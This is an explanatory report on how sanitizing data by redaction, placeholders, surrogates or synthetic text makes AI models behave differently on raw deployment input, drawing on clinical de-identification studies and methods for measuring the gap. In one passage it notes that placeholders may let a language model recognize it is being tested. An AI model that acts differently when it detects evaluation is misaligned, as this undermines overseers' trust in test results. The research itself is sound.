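# Behavioural gaps between sanitized training or test data and raw deployment inputs

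## What sanitized data is and how it can change a model's behaviour

Developers often sanitize the data they use to train or test an AI model by removing or replacing names, dates, other identifying details and sometimes other unwanted material. Once deployed, the model usually receives raw input, with its names, dates, typing errors and formatting intact. The reverse can also happen, when a model trained on raw text receives input that a filter has cleaned. A behavioural gap is a difference between how the model behaves on sanitized data and how it behaves on raw data. It matters most where a failure can hurt someone, because the evidence that a model is safe often comes from only one kind of data.

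### One line from a hospital note, five ways

The top row of the table shows an invented line from an emergency department. Warfarin slows blood clotting, so a clinician who reads the line will worry about internal bleeding and want to know who took the drug and when.

| Form | The line |
|---|---|
| Raw | Margaret Doyle, 91, came to Hillcrest Hospital on 3 March 2024 after a fall; her daughter Ruth says Margaret last took warfarin on 1 March. |
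| Redaction | [REDACTED], [REDACTED], came to [REDACTED] on [REDACTED] after a fall; her daughter [REDACTED] says [REDACTED] last took warfarin on [REDACTED]. |
| Consistent placeholders | PERSON-1, AGE-1, came to HOSPITAL-1 on DATE-1 after a fall; her daughter PERSON-2 says PERSON-1 last took warfarin on DATE-2. |
| Surrogates | Helen Carver, 92, came to Northgate Hospital on 19 August 2025 after a fall; her daughter Joan says Helen last took warfarin on 17 August. |
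| Synthetic data | Carol Hughes, 84, presented to Lakeside Medical Center on 12 May 2023 following a fall at home while taking a blood thinner. |

Redaction keeps the fall, the drug and the word "daughter". It removes the age and the two days since the last dose, and makes it unclear whether the mother or the daughter takes warfarin. Lukmanjaya, Cox and colleagues (2026) give a more serious example, also invented, in *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)*. A drunk man comes home and hits the mother in the face in one version and the child in the other. After redaction, the two reports are identical.

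Placeholders keep people distinct only if they are used consistently. Labelling everybody PERSON shows what kind of thing is missing but merges people just as redaction does. Numbered labels such as PERSON-1 and PERSON-2 keep people separate but don't show that one of them is a child. Similarly, DATE-1 and DATE-2 in the table don't show which date came first or how far apart the dates are. Lukmanjaya and colleagues therefore use labels for roles, such as MOTHER and CHILD, and write dates relative to the day of the report.

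A note with surrogates reads like a real one, and how much of the original information it keeps depends on the program that picks them. In *Generation of Surrogates for De-Identification of Electronic Health Records*, Chen, Jonnagaddala and colleagues describe a program they wrote for Australian pathology reports. It chooses a first name of the same gender, treats "John Smith" and "J Smith" as the same man, and moves all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, between 1 and 730. The table follows that method with a shift of 534 days, which preserves the two-day gap but turns a Sunday at the end of winter into a Tuesday in August. The program does not handle misspelt names, and it leaves the names of holidays unchanged. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes another system, which matches surrogate names for gender but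 not for ethnicity.

The synthetic line keeps the topic and roughly the style of a clinical note, but it omits every fact about Margaret Doyle and the awkward detail that the history comes from a relative.

De-identification software never detects identifiers perfectly. *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* (Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis, 2024) splits de-identification into two steps, detecting the identifiers and then replacing them. Suppose a batch of notes contains 50 identifiers, and the software marks 48 passages, 45 of them correctly. Its recall, the share of identifiers that it found, is 45/50, or 0.90. Its precision, the share of marked passages that are identifiers, is 45/48, or about 0.94. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.92. The five misses leave real identifiers in text that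 its users believe to be clean. The three false marks damage the text. In an example from the paper, the software marks the word "fracture" as an identifier and replaces it with something irrelevant.

Surrogates help hide the real names that the program misses. A real name stands out among rows of labels, but a reader can hardly pick it out among invented names, an effect known in the field as "hiding in plain sight". Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* that if the program consistently replaces "Sandy" with "Sara", a single "Sandy" it misses is conspicuous again.

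### Reasons for sanitizing, and the Safe Harbor rule

Privacy law is the main reason for sanitizing data in health care. HHS, the US health department, explains in its guidance that removing identifiers lowers the risk to patients and so lets other people use their records for research and policy. Another reason, specific to machine learning, is that language models memorize parts of their training text. Vakili and colleagues cite successful attempts to extract such text from GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Synthetic data do not fully avoid this problem, because the model that generates them may reproduce parts of its own training data.

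In the United States the governing law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA. Its privacy regulation, which eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* reproduces, allows two routes to de-identified data. On one, a qualified expert determines and documents that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The other, Safe Harbor, is a checklist. The holder of the data must remove eighteen kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

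- names, and all places smaller than a state (the first three digits of a postal code may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people);
- every part of a date except the year, where the date relates directly to the person, such as birth, admission, discharge or death;
- telephone and fax numbers, and email, web and internet protocol addresses;
- social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers, and the identifying numbers of vehicles and devices;
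- fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric identifiers, full-face photographs, and any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The holder may keep ages of 89 or below but must remove any age over 89 and any date that reveals it, even a bare year. The holder may, however, put everyone over 89 into a single group, "90 or older". In HHS's examples, "January 1, 2009" becomes "2009", and the birth year of a patient who was born in 1910 and received care in 2010 becomes "on or before 1920".

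Completing the checklist is not enough if the holder actually knows that the remaining information could identify someone. For example, a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university fails for this reason. The rule covers free text as well as database fields, but it does not require removing doctors' names.

Safe Harbor removes the names Margaret Doyle and Ruth, changes 91 to "90 or older", and reduces both 3 March and 1 March to "2024". Its list of identifiers doesn't include hospitals, but it does include towns, and a hospital's name often reveals its town. The resulting record is lawful to share, but it no longer shows whether the last dose of warfarin came two days or two months before the fall. HHS warns that de-identification loses information and still leaves a very small risk of identification.

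### Distribution shift

Here, a distribution describes how often each kind of thing appears in a dataset, such as how many notes mention a fall, how many surnames are Smith, or how many lines contain a bracket. A model learns these frequencies in training, and its behaviour depends on them. Distribution shift is a difference between the frequencies in the data a developer used to train or test the model and those in the data it receives in use.

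Data can shift for many reasons. A hospital may start to see older patients, or a new records system may change the layout of notes. Sanitizing is unusual because it can change the text while the patients and events stay exactly the same. For example, the string PERSON-1 almost never appears in raw clinical notes but may be among the most common strings in a sanitized set.

How much harm a shift does depends on where the model is weak. Suppose a model mishandles 1% of lines without a date and 10% of lines with one. If a tenth of the test lines contain dates, the test error rate will be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. If half the lines in deployment contain dates, the same unchanged model will have an error rate of 5.5%.

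### Three ways sanitizing can change behaviour

Sanitizing can remove information that a model needs. A system that flags dangerous falls may need the patient's age, and one that checks doses needs the number of days between them. Realistic surrogates do not guarantee that this information survives. In *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025) filled the gaps in a set of hospital notes with random dates from 2010 to 2022 and random ages from 1 to 110. This is a reasonable way to teach a model what dates and ages look like, but it can put a discharge before the admission or change a woman's age from 91 to 34. Training on such text gives a model no basis for connecting age with risk, so it may not use a true age when it later reads one.

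*The replacements vary less than the originals.* Landes and colleagues worked on notes from MIMIC-III, a widely used public collection of about two million notes from a Boston hospital. In these notes, any physician's surname appears as the words "Doctor Last Name" between brackets and asterisks. By the team's count, such masks make up 6% of the collection. They hypothesized that models trained on this text learn the masks instead of the varied names that belong there. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each value, measures this variety. It is about 10 bits for a slot that a thousand surnames fill equally often and zero for a slot that always holds the same mask.

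Surrogates restore much of this variety but seldom all of it. Lists of names contain few misspellings, and invented telephone numbers all follow the official format. A list of names that ignores ethnicity may give a model little practice with the names of some patients it will serve. Synthetic text can vary even less. *Measuring the gap* (Cornelius and Rinaldi, 2026) notes that programs that fill in templates produce limited variety. Even notes from language models can differ obviously from real ones. Those that Cornelius and Rinaldi generated were two or three sentences long, while the clinical records they used as a benchmark had about sixty.

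*The replacement marks become a signal.* Suppose that notes on patients who later die contain more dates and more relatives' names than other notes do. After redaction, a model that predicts death can score well on a test of redacted notes by counting the marks that replace them, but raw notes have no marks to count. *From Redaction to Restoration* (Kline, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2026) raises the same worry about medical images, where black boxes over burned-in text alter the brightness and edges around them. The paper argues that a model may fit to these traces of de-identification and then do worse on a clinic's unaltered images.

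Surrogates leave fewer traces, though they can create accidental ones. Osborne and colleagues describe a psychiatry note that mentions "UAB ER", the emergency room of a hospital in Alabama. Software that searches for tumour markers found none in the original note, but it reported one after a surrogate changed the name to "ACH ER", apparently because it now read "ER" as oestrogen receptor. Placeholders or stock names may also help a large language model recognize that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness and is discussed later, with replayed conversations.

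The three mechanisms can act together, but they need different fixes. For example, more varied surrogates can fix a narrow list of names but not a lost interval between two doses, which can be preserved by shifting both dates by the same amount. Sanitizing may cause no gap when a behaviour depends on words that the process leaves unchanged, such as "fall" and "warfarin".

### Two directions of mismatch

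In the more common case, a developer trains or tests a model on sanitized text and then deploys it on raw input. Widely used tools produce such sanitized text by replacing identifiers with short labels. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) lists Microsoft's Presidio and OpenAI's privacy filter among the tools that use labels such as [NAME] or [EMAIL]. The deployed model then receives real names, irregular dates and misspellings that it has rarely or never seen. Raw input also creates opportunities for harm that the test could not contain. For example, a model cannot leak a patient's name from a note in which every name is already [REDACTED], so a perfect privacy score on such notes is no evidence about whether the model would leak names from raw ones.

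In the reverse case, the model learned from raw text but receives prompts that a filter has sanitized. *Redakto* (2026) presents a tool that anonymizes text before a language model receives it. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes another that puts invented values into each live prompt and keeps an encrypted map back to the originals. The model's training data has usually included many names and dates, so the greater risk is that the filter removes or garbles information. A user who asks whether two medicines taken on two dates overlap will get a poor answer if the filter replaces both dates with the same placeholder. Developers will miss this problem if they test the model only on raw prompts.

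The basic way to measure a behavioural gap is to train one model on sanitized text and another on raw text, test each on both kinds of text, and compare the four results.

### Safety-relevant behaviour, and what averages hide

Behaviour is safety-relevant if its failure can harm someone. Four such failures recur in this field: leaking an identifier, missing an emergency, treating groups unequally, and giving help that the developer has disallowed. Each can depend on details that sanitizing changes. Ages and the time between events can determine whether a situation is an emergency. Unequal treatment may start from a name that suggests a person's sex or ethnicity, and it can be hidden when every name is replaced with PERSON-1. A request for a particular woman's home address is easier to recognize as dangerous when it names her than when it calls her PERSON-2.

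Accuracy can stay the same while a model's behaviour changes, because harmful failures tend to be rare. For example, a model might screen 10,000 notes, 100 of which describe emergencies. On the sanitized notes, it catches 95 emergencies and raises 395 false alarms. On the raw notes, it catches 75 and raises 375 false alarms. It makes 400 errors on each version, so accuracy is 96% both times. But recall for emergencies falls from 0.95 to 0.75, and 20 more patients go without urgent care.

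Averages over categories can also hide poor results in a single category. Lukmanjaya and colleagues report that their de-identification program had an average recall above 0.88 over nine kinds of identifier, but recall for the weakest kind was 0.61. Judging whether text is safe to release requires the lower figure, and judging a deployed model likewise requires separate results for each kind of failure and each group of people.

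## Measuring the gap by training and testing on both versions of the text

If one model is trained on raw text and another on sanitized text, testing both models on both kinds of text gives four scores. A study that reports only two of these scores can look far more reassuring than it should.

### The four pairings

A developer can run the test as follows.

1. Divide the records into a training set and a test set, keeping all of a patient's records on the same side. Do this before sanitizing, so that the raw version of a note never sits in one set and its sanitized version in the other.
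2. Sanitize a copy of both sets and carry the labels across. If the task is to find identifiers, mark them by the same rules in both copies.
3. Train one model on the raw training set and one on the sanitized training set, with the same starting model, settings and number of training steps. Repeat with several random seeds.
4. Test every model on both test sets, and score each kind of failure separately.

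Write S(train, test) for a score, with p for sanitized text and r for raw text. S(p,p) is the matched test that a developer with only sanitized data can run. S(p,r) is the crossed test, which resembles deployment. The matched test is too optimistic by S(p,p) − S(p,r). Adding and subtracting S(r,r), the score of a model that both learns from raw text and reads it, splits this optimism into two parts:

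S(p,p) − S(p,r) = [S(p,p) − S(r,r)] + [S(r,r) − S(p,r)]

The difficulty difference, S(p,p) − S(r,r), is how much easier the task becomes when all the text is sanitized. The training penalty, S(r,r) − S(p,r), is how much worse a model does on raw text because it learned from sanitized text.

The same identity holds for any change of domain, such as from film reviews to hotel reviews. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model scores 90 on the kind of text it was trained on and 75 on another kind. If a second model, trained on that other kind, scores 80 on it, the first model's 15-point fall consists of 10 points of difficulty and a 5-point training penalty. If the second model scores only 70, the penalty is −5, and the first model is the better one even on the unfamiliar text. After measuring more than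 14,000 such shifts across 21 models, Calderon and colleagues concluded that harder test text often explains a large fall.

People who use the deployed model experience S(p,r) however the gap splits between a training penalty and a difficulty difference, but the split matters for deciding what to do. More realistic surrogates or training on raw text inside a secure environment may shrink a training penalty. Neither will remove a difficulty difference, because a model trained on raw text faces it too. If there is a difficulty difference, the developer has to lower the estimate of how well the system works or build a better model.

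The remaining score, S(r,p), describes a raw-trained model that reads filtered input, a case that a later section takes up.

### A worked case from Swedish hospital notes

Hospitals struggle to share training data for de-identification software because the data must contain the identifiers that the software is meant to find. Berg, Chomutare and Dalianis (2019), in *Building a De-identification System for Real Swedish Clinical Text*, tried to avoid this problem by training models on annotated notes from a Stockholm hospital in which a program had replaced every identifier with a surrogate. Their main model was a conditional random field (CRF), a statistical method that labels each word using clues such as its spelling, its neighbours and whether it appears in a list of names.

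Recall is the safety-relevant score here, because an identifier the model misses stays in the text. The table gives recall for each pairing, with the number of identifiers missed per 1,000 in brackets.

| Training text | Tested on surrogates | Tested on raw text |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 92.22% (78) | 49.83% (502) |
| Raw | 77.80% (222) | 85.30% (147) |

A hospital that trained a model on the surrogate notes and tested it on held-out surrogate notes would expect the model to miss 78 of every 1,000 identifiers. On its patients' actual notes, the model would miss about 502 if those notes resembled the ones in Stockholm. The surrogate test is therefore too optimistic by 42.39 percentage points, or 424 misses per 1,000. Of these, 69 would occur even with a model trained on raw notes (the difficulty difference, 6.92 points), and the other 355 come from training on surrogates (the training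 penalty, 35.47 points).

Somewhat fewer than 502 would remain fully exposed, because Berg and colleagues counted only exact matches. A model that marked two dates but not the dash between them got no credit.

Results for each type of identifier help explain the fall. In the next table, "distinct" is the share of identifiers of that type that are unique, so a low figure means the same few values recur.

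| Identifier | Distinct, raw | Distinct, surrogates | Recall, surrogates to surrogates | Recall, raw to raw | Recall, surrogates to raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 79% | 24% | 98% | 92% | 72% |
| Last name | 86% | 15% | 98% | 93% | 39% |
| Full date | 89% | 25% | 86% | 95% | 22% |
| Partial date | 72% | 6% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Care unit | 73% | 13% | 88% | 64% | 16% |
| Location | 84% | 94% | 74% | 58% | 54% |
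| Phone number | 92% | 78% | 80% | 83% | 74% |
| Age | 97% | 80% | 68% | 69% | 81% |

The results for last names fit the explanation that surrogates vary too little. The replacement program drew from a short list, so only 15% of surrogate last names were distinct, against 86% of the real ones. A model can do well on such text by learning the list, but it then fails on last names outside it. Repetition can't be the only factor, though, because partial dates repeated even more than last names and recall for them didn't fall, presumably because an unfamiliar partial date still looks like a date.

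The model failed on full dates because it had learned the four-digit years written by the replacement program, while the hospital's staff wrote years with two digits. Berg and colleagues point out that a simple rule for date formats could fix much of this.

The program's replacements for care units were more general than the names clinicians used, and its list contained no infirmaries, which are fairly common in the raw notes. Many of the small rural places it used as surrogate locations also had misleading names ending in "-gården", which in the raw notes usually belongs to a care unit. Care units make up about 30% of the identifying words in the raw notes, so their recall of 16% sharply lowers overall recall.

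The two versions also differ in ways a cleaner experiment would avoid. The raw corpus has 7,647 identifying words and the surrogate corpus 6,217, partly because the program often replaced a longer name with a single word. Some of the surrogate care units were so general that the annotators of the raw notes would not have marked them. The 35-point penalty therefore reflects this replacement program, including its effects on the labels and the amount of training material, and a better program could produce a much smaller penalty.

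Berg and colleagues repeated the experiment with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older type of neural network that reads text one word at a time. Recall was 81.79% when the network was trained and tested on surrogates, 78.62% when it was trained and tested on raw text, and 55.10% when it was trained on surrogates and tested on raw text. An LSTM needs word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent how words are used. The network trained on raw text used vectors built from 200 million words of clinical notes, while the network trained on surrogates used vectors built from 21 million words of a medical journal, which contains nothing sensitive. The training penalty of 23.5 points therefore mixes the effect of surrogates with the effect of poorer vectors. The total optimism of 26.7 points avoids this problem because both scores come from models that used the journal's vectors.

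### Crossed tests before and since

Yeniterzi, Aberdeen and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of personal identifier resynthesis on clinical text de-identification*, ran all four pairings of training and test text nine years earlier. They used an open-source de-identification tool and the records of more than 500 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, including laboratory reports, medication orders, discharge summaries and clinical notes. When the tool was trained and tested on the same kind of text, F1 was 0.980 for surrogates and 0.960 for raw text. It was 0.862 when the tool was trained on raw text and tested on surrogates, and 0.728 when it was trained on surrogates and tested on raw text.

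A later summary of these results, by Vakili and colleagues, describes F1 as falling from 0.862 to 0.728. Both figures are crossed scores, from different models tested on different text. A developer who trusted the matched test would see F1 fall from 0.980 to 0.728. Of that drop, 0.020 is difficulty difference and 0.232 is training penalty.

Accuracy in the same experiment fell only from 0.998 to 0.942, because most words in a medical record are not identifiers.

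In both studies, surrogate-trained models lost more performance on raw text than raw-trained models lost on surrogates. A fair comparison tests both models on the same text. Yeniterzi and colleagues found that the surrogate-trained model led by 0.118 on surrogates, while the raw-trained model led by 0.232 on raw text. They explain that surrogates make the records more regular than real ones. A model trained on irregular text can handle regular text better than a model trained on regular text can handle irregular text.

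These early measurements used old types of model, and the size of the gaps may not carry over to current ones. A newer crossed test found a much smaller gap. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, built two detectors from the same compact Dutch language model. They trained one on 4,470 raw notes from Antwerp University Hospital and the other on 6,493 synthetic notes that a language model and some rule-based programs generated from invented cases. The detector trained on raw notes had a recall of 98.9% on raw notes and 96.6% on synthetic ones. The detector trained on synthetic notes had a recall of 99.8% on synthetic notes and 96.1% on raw ones.

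The table splits the optimism in each experiment, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Score | Matched, S(p,p) | Crossed, S(p,r) | Optimism | Difficulty difference | Training penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeniterzi and colleagues | F1 | 98.0 | 72.8 | 25.2 | 2.0 | 23.2 |
| Berg and colleagues, CRF | Recall | 92.2 | 49.8 | 42.4 | 6.9 | 35.5 |
| Berg and colleagues, LSTM | Recall | 81.8 | 55.1 | 26.7 | 3.2 | 23.5 |
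| Hellemans and colleagues | Recall | 99.8 | 96.1 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

Newer models probably explain part of the small gap in Antwerp, but the experiment also differs from the Swedish one in other ways. Hellemans and colleagues deliberately varied the format of their synthetic notes. They scored the share of identifying characters that the detector marked, whatever label it gave them, which is more lenient than requiring exact matches. They also added rules that complete partly detected dates, and supplied the names of patients and caregivers from each note's metadata. Without those names, recall was 95.3% when the detector was trained on synthetic notes and tested on raw ones. The two training sets are separate collections, not two versions of the same notes, so the 2.8-point penalty includes the effect of any difference in what the notes are about.

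Even a 3.7-point gap can matter, because it is the difference between 2 missed characters per 1,000 in the matched test and 39 in the crossed test. The exact ratio is uncertain because the matched score is so close to 100%, but a hospital that planned for the lower figure would badly underestimate how much identifying text it was releasing.

The average also obscures the weakness that Berg and colleagues encountered. For the names of healthcare organizations in the hospital notes, the hospital-trained detector had a recall of 94.7%, compared with 77.0% for the synthetic-trained one. Lists of people and dates seem easier to invent accurately than lists of clinics, wards and departments, whose names follow local habits.

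Hellemans and colleagues then tested both detectors on 100 notes from a Belgian general practice, and the order reversed. The synthetic-trained detector had a recall of 90.3% and the hospital-trained one 87.0%. A single physician annotated these notes, so some of the fall from the hospital scores could reflect how that person marked them, but both detectors were scored against the same annotations. The order probably reversed because the hospital-trained detector had learned the hospital's conventions along with the task. In the four pairings, r therefore has to be raw text from the place where the model will work, because a training penalty measured on raw text from elsewhere may have the wrong sign.

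Other synthetic text transfers far worse. Cornelius and Rinaldi trained detectors on 20,000 short synthetic notes for each kind of identifier. For addresses, F1 was 0.997 on other synthetic notes and 0.027 on a benchmark of long clinical notes. For dates, which have more regular forms, F1 was 0.945 on the synthetic notes and 0.430 on the benchmark. No detector in the study was trained on the clinical benchmark, so S(r,r) is missing, and the drop can't be divided between the effect of synthetic training data and the difficulty of the clinical notes.

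Cornelius and Rinaldi also tried to predict such a fall from the texts alone, which would help a developer who has raw text but no labels for it. They computed 24 measures of how two collections differ. The best of them, which compare the frequencies of words and word pairs, had a correlation of 0.54 with the loss in F1, and so account for only about 29% of its variation (0.54²). These measures could help a developer avoid an unsuitable training set, but the developer would still need to label some raw text and run the crossed test to measure the loss.

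### Why two matched tests are not enough

Vakili and colleagues ran the largest study that reports no harm from surrogates. They started with two versions of BERT, a language model of about 110 million parameters that classifies text rather than writing it. One was pretrained on a large body of raw Swedish clinical text, and the other on the same text with surrogates. They then trained both models on five datasets, each in a raw version and two surrogate versions made by de-identification programs of different quality. The tasks included assigning diagnosis codes, finding mentions of drugs and body parts, judging how certain a diagnosis was, and recognizing harm from a drug. They trained each of the 30 combinations of model, dataset and version ten times, producing 300 models.

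Models trained only on surrogate text did about as well as models trained only on raw text. For diagnosis codes, F1 was 0.821 for the all-raw combination and 0.825 or 0.832 for the all-surrogate ones. For drugs, body parts and other clinical terms, it was 0.851 for the all-raw combination and 0.856 or 0.853 for the all-surrogate ones. Vakili and colleagues ran 150 significance tests, and 24 showed a difference. None of the 24 showed an all-surrogate combination doing worse than the all-raw one. In eleven, the model that used raw data in the final training stage did better, but in eight of these it also had the stronger starting model. With 150 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce seven or eight differences.

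This is good evidence that surrogates leave the tasks learnable, but not evidence about deployment on raw text, because Vakili and colleagues tested the surrogate-trained models on surrogate text. They compared S(p,p) with S(r,r), which measures the difference in difficulty but not the training penalty. If Berg and colleagues had made only this comparison in the older experiments, they would have reported a recall of 92% with surrogates and 85% with raw text, and concluded that surrogates make a slightly better detector.

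The penalty is likely to be smaller on these clinical tasks than on finding identifiers, because a detector looks for the words that sanitizing replaces, while a diagnosis usually depends on words that it leaves alone. Vakili and colleagues cite an estimate that identifiers make up only about 1.6% of the text in these records. Their program also made fairly mild changes. It moved dates by one or two weeks, changed ages by a few years, and drew on 244,000 first names and 34,000 surnames, far more than the short lists in the early Swedish work. The penalty may well be close to zero, but the published scores can't confirm this. Testing each surrogate-trained model again on the raw version of the same documents would be an easy way to find out.

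On one of the five tasks, recognizing harm from a drug, F1 was only about 0.19 to 0.21 in every combination, so this task could hardly have revealed a loss in performance.

The earlier study by Vakili and Dalianis (2022), *Utility Preservation of Clinical Text After De-Identification*, also does not specify whether the models trained on surrogates were tested on raw or surrogate text. It covers three of the tasks, with F1 of 0.86 for diagnosis codes from either training text, 0.74 (raw) against 0.75 (surrogates) for the certainty of a diagnosis, and 0.85 against 0.86 for clinical terms. None of the differences is statistically significant. The paper and its accompanying poster describe the test data only as held out. Because Vakili and Dalianis ran cross-validation, in which each part of a dataset serves in turn as the test set, the models trained on surrogates were probably tested on surrogates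 too. The study should count as a matched test until someone confirms otherwise.

### Training time and the choice of score

Two trained models can also differ because one trained longer than the other. *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (Brundage, 2026) tested every detector on the same 3,750 real notes from veterinary practices and measured the share of notes in which the detector missed at least one identifier. For detectors trained only on real notes, that share was 6.32% under one training schedule and between 3.50% and 3.81% under others, a difference Brundage attributes to the schedules.

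Adding synthetic notes to the real ones under the first schedule lowered the share from 6.32% to 4.02%, but the larger training set also meant more training steps. When Brundage gave every detector 4,000 steps, the share was about 3.5% with or without synthetic notes. A developer who runs the four pairings on training sets of different sizes could similarly overstate or understate the effect of the data, so the number of steps should be equal.

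Brundage also kept the size of the training set fixed and replaced real notes with synthetic ones. When the share of real notes dropped from 100% to 5%, F1 fell from 0.847 to 0.820, while the share of test notes with a miss rose from 3.64% to 5.45%, or from roughly 137 notes to 204. Only 1,085 of the test notes contained any identifier, so the detector missed something in about 19% of those notes, up from about 13%. F1 changed little even though the number of notes that would be unsafe to release rose by 50%. The score in the four pairings should therefore count the failure that does the harm, which for software that clears documents for release is a document that still contains an identifier.

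### Testing one fixed model on both versions

Many developers can't retrain the model they use, perhaps because another company supplies it. They can still give it the raw and sanitized versions of each message and compare the answers. This shows how much a sanitized test overstates that model's performance on raw text. It can't separate the causes of the overstatement, because that requires scores from a second model trained on the other version of the text.

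Suppose a team has sanitized and raw versions of the same 500 messages and marks each of the model's answers right or wrong. The model answers 450 correctly when the messages are sanitized and 430 when they are raw, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. The most useful feature of the data is that every raw message is paired with a sanitized version. An ordinary comparison of proportions would ignore this pairing and treat the results as two separate samples of 500, giving a borderline p-value of about 0.05.

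McNemar's test uses the pairs. In this example, 420 messages get a right answer in both versions and 40 get a wrong answer in both. These 460 carry no information about which version is harder. Of the other 40, 30 turn from right to wrong when the team switches to raw text, and 10 turn from wrong to right. If the switch made no difference overall, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

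(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10

Accuracy fell by an estimated 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 6.5. The p-value is about 0.002, so chance alone would rarely produce a fall this large.

The statistic measures only the net change. If the model's answers had changed from right to wrong on 20 messages and from wrong to right on another 20, it would be zero, even though the model had behaved differently on 40 messages. The team should report both counts and read the affected messages, because three new errors on reports of chest pain might be a reason not to deploy, while thirty on requests for opening hours are a nuisance.

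Language models that choose their words partly at random can give different answers to the same message. Running the raw messages twice shows how many answers change by chance. If 35 of 500 answers change between two identical runs, 40 changes between the raw and sanitized versions would suggest an effect only if they clearly tended in one direction.

McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Twenty messages from the same patient, or twenty names in the same note, are not independent, because one unusual way of writing can cause errors in all twenty. Hellemans and colleagues tested their two finished detectors on notes in which they changed one feature at a time, such as the names, capital letters or date format. They checked whether each detector still found each identifier and labelled it correctly. To account for the dependence within notes, they estimated uncertainty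 by resampling whole notes 10,000 times, keeping each original with its altered version.

Swapping the names for other names made no significant difference to either detector. Changing how patients' names were written, for example to initials or a first name alone, lowered the hospital-trained detector's recall on the synthetic notes by 19.2 points but did not lower the synthetic-trained detector's. Moving dates into the past or future lowered recall on the hospital notes by 4.8 points for the hospital-trained detector and 4.0 for the synthetic-trained one. Some of these comparisons use only a few dozen notes, so the sizes are rough. Still, the date result is a problem for anyone who sanitizes test data by shifting dates, because the shift can change a detector's behaviour even when the format and intervals stay the same.

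## Choosing how to sanitize training text

A developer who cannot train on raw text has to decide what to use instead. Redacting the identifiers takes the least work, and replacing them with surrogates takes more. Synthetic text replaces the records entirely, though a developer with access to some real records can mix them with synthetic ones. How much the choice matters depends largely on whether the model's task requires recognizing identifiers.

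### When redaction is good enough

Redaction is a poor way to prepare training text for a detector of personal information because it removes every example of what a name or an address looks like. In *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, Sadani and Kumar trained a small detector from scratch on 400 English documents and tested it on 100 other, unaltered documents. F1 was 0.960 after training on the original documents and 0.656 after training on documents with surrogate identifiers. When they replaced each identifier with a label such as [PRIVATE_PERSON], F1 was 0.000 in all five training runs. The detector had learned to mark the labels, so it marked no identifiers in the test documents, which contained no labels.

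A program generated the unsanitized test documents by filling in seven form templates, including payslips, invoices and bank statements, with invented values. The training documents used the same templates, so a detector could do well partly by learning where names and account numbers appear on each form. The detector trained on originals had a further advantage because its training values came from the same generator as the test values. The gap between 0.656 and 0.960 is therefore weak evidence about hospital notes or customer emails. The zero result probably generalizes better, since training only on labels gives a detector no examples of names to mark. A model previously trained on ordinary text might still do somewhat better than zero.

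Redaction hurts performance much less when the task does not involve identifiers. Ben Cheikh Larbi, Burchardt and Roller (2022), in *Which anonymization technique is best for which NLP task?*, trained models on altered clinical text and tested them on the unaltered versions. Their six datasets covered tasks such as classifying a patient's smoking status, finding medical terms and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing every detected identifier with "XXXX" changed the scores by between −1.2% and +1.6%, and none of the losses was statistically significant. But masking every number lowered the score by 5.1% on a dataset where the model had to find drug strengths and doses.

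This experiment resembles the crossed test that most studies omit, except that its unaltered text was not raw. Two of the datasets consist of sentences from MIMIC-III, a Boston hospital collection in which masks already replace identifiers. Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues also cite a third dataset, the one with the drug doses, as an example of data that its owners de-identified before sharing. The experiment therefore largely compares one kind of replacement with another. It supports redaction for tasks that can ignore identifiers, but it can't rule out a loss when real names and dates appear.

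### Redacted or surrogate text in pretraining

Many models are pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned on a smaller labelled set. Sanitizing only the pretraining text may do less harm, because the model can still learn from fine-tuning what identifiers look like.

Landes and colleagues tested this with two copies of MIMIC-III, one with its 11.2 million masks and one with surrogates in their place. They continued pretraining four language models on each copy. The four were a smaller and a larger version of RoBERTa, originally trained on English text, and of XLM-RoBERTa, originally trained on text in many languages. They then fine-tuned all eight models to find identifiers in i2b2 2014, a public benchmark of 1,304 records from 296 patients, and tested them on held-out records from that benchmark. The table gives scores averaged over categories of identifier, so a rare category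 counts as much as a common one.

| Model | Precision, masks | Precision, surrogates | Recall, masks | Recall, surrogates | F1, masks | F1, surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base | 97.89 | 97.58 | 97.45 | 97.43 | 97.66 | 97.49 |
| RoBERTa large | 98.67 | 98.11 | 98.15 | 98.31 | 98.40 | 98.20 |
| XLM-RoBERTa base | 97.30 | 96.74 | 96.54 | 97.76 | 96.88 | 97.24 |
| XLM-RoBERTa large | 97.83 | 97.61 | 97.56 | 98.37 | 97.69 | 97.99 |

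Masks gave a higher F1 for RoBERTa large, surrogates gave a higher F1 for both multilingual models, and the difference for RoBERTa base was not significant. Landes and colleagues had expected surrogates to do better in all four models. Surrogates lowered precision in all four, but raised recall in three and barely changed it in the fourth. This trade-off usually suits software that removes identifiers, because missing a name does more harm than removing a medical term by mistake.

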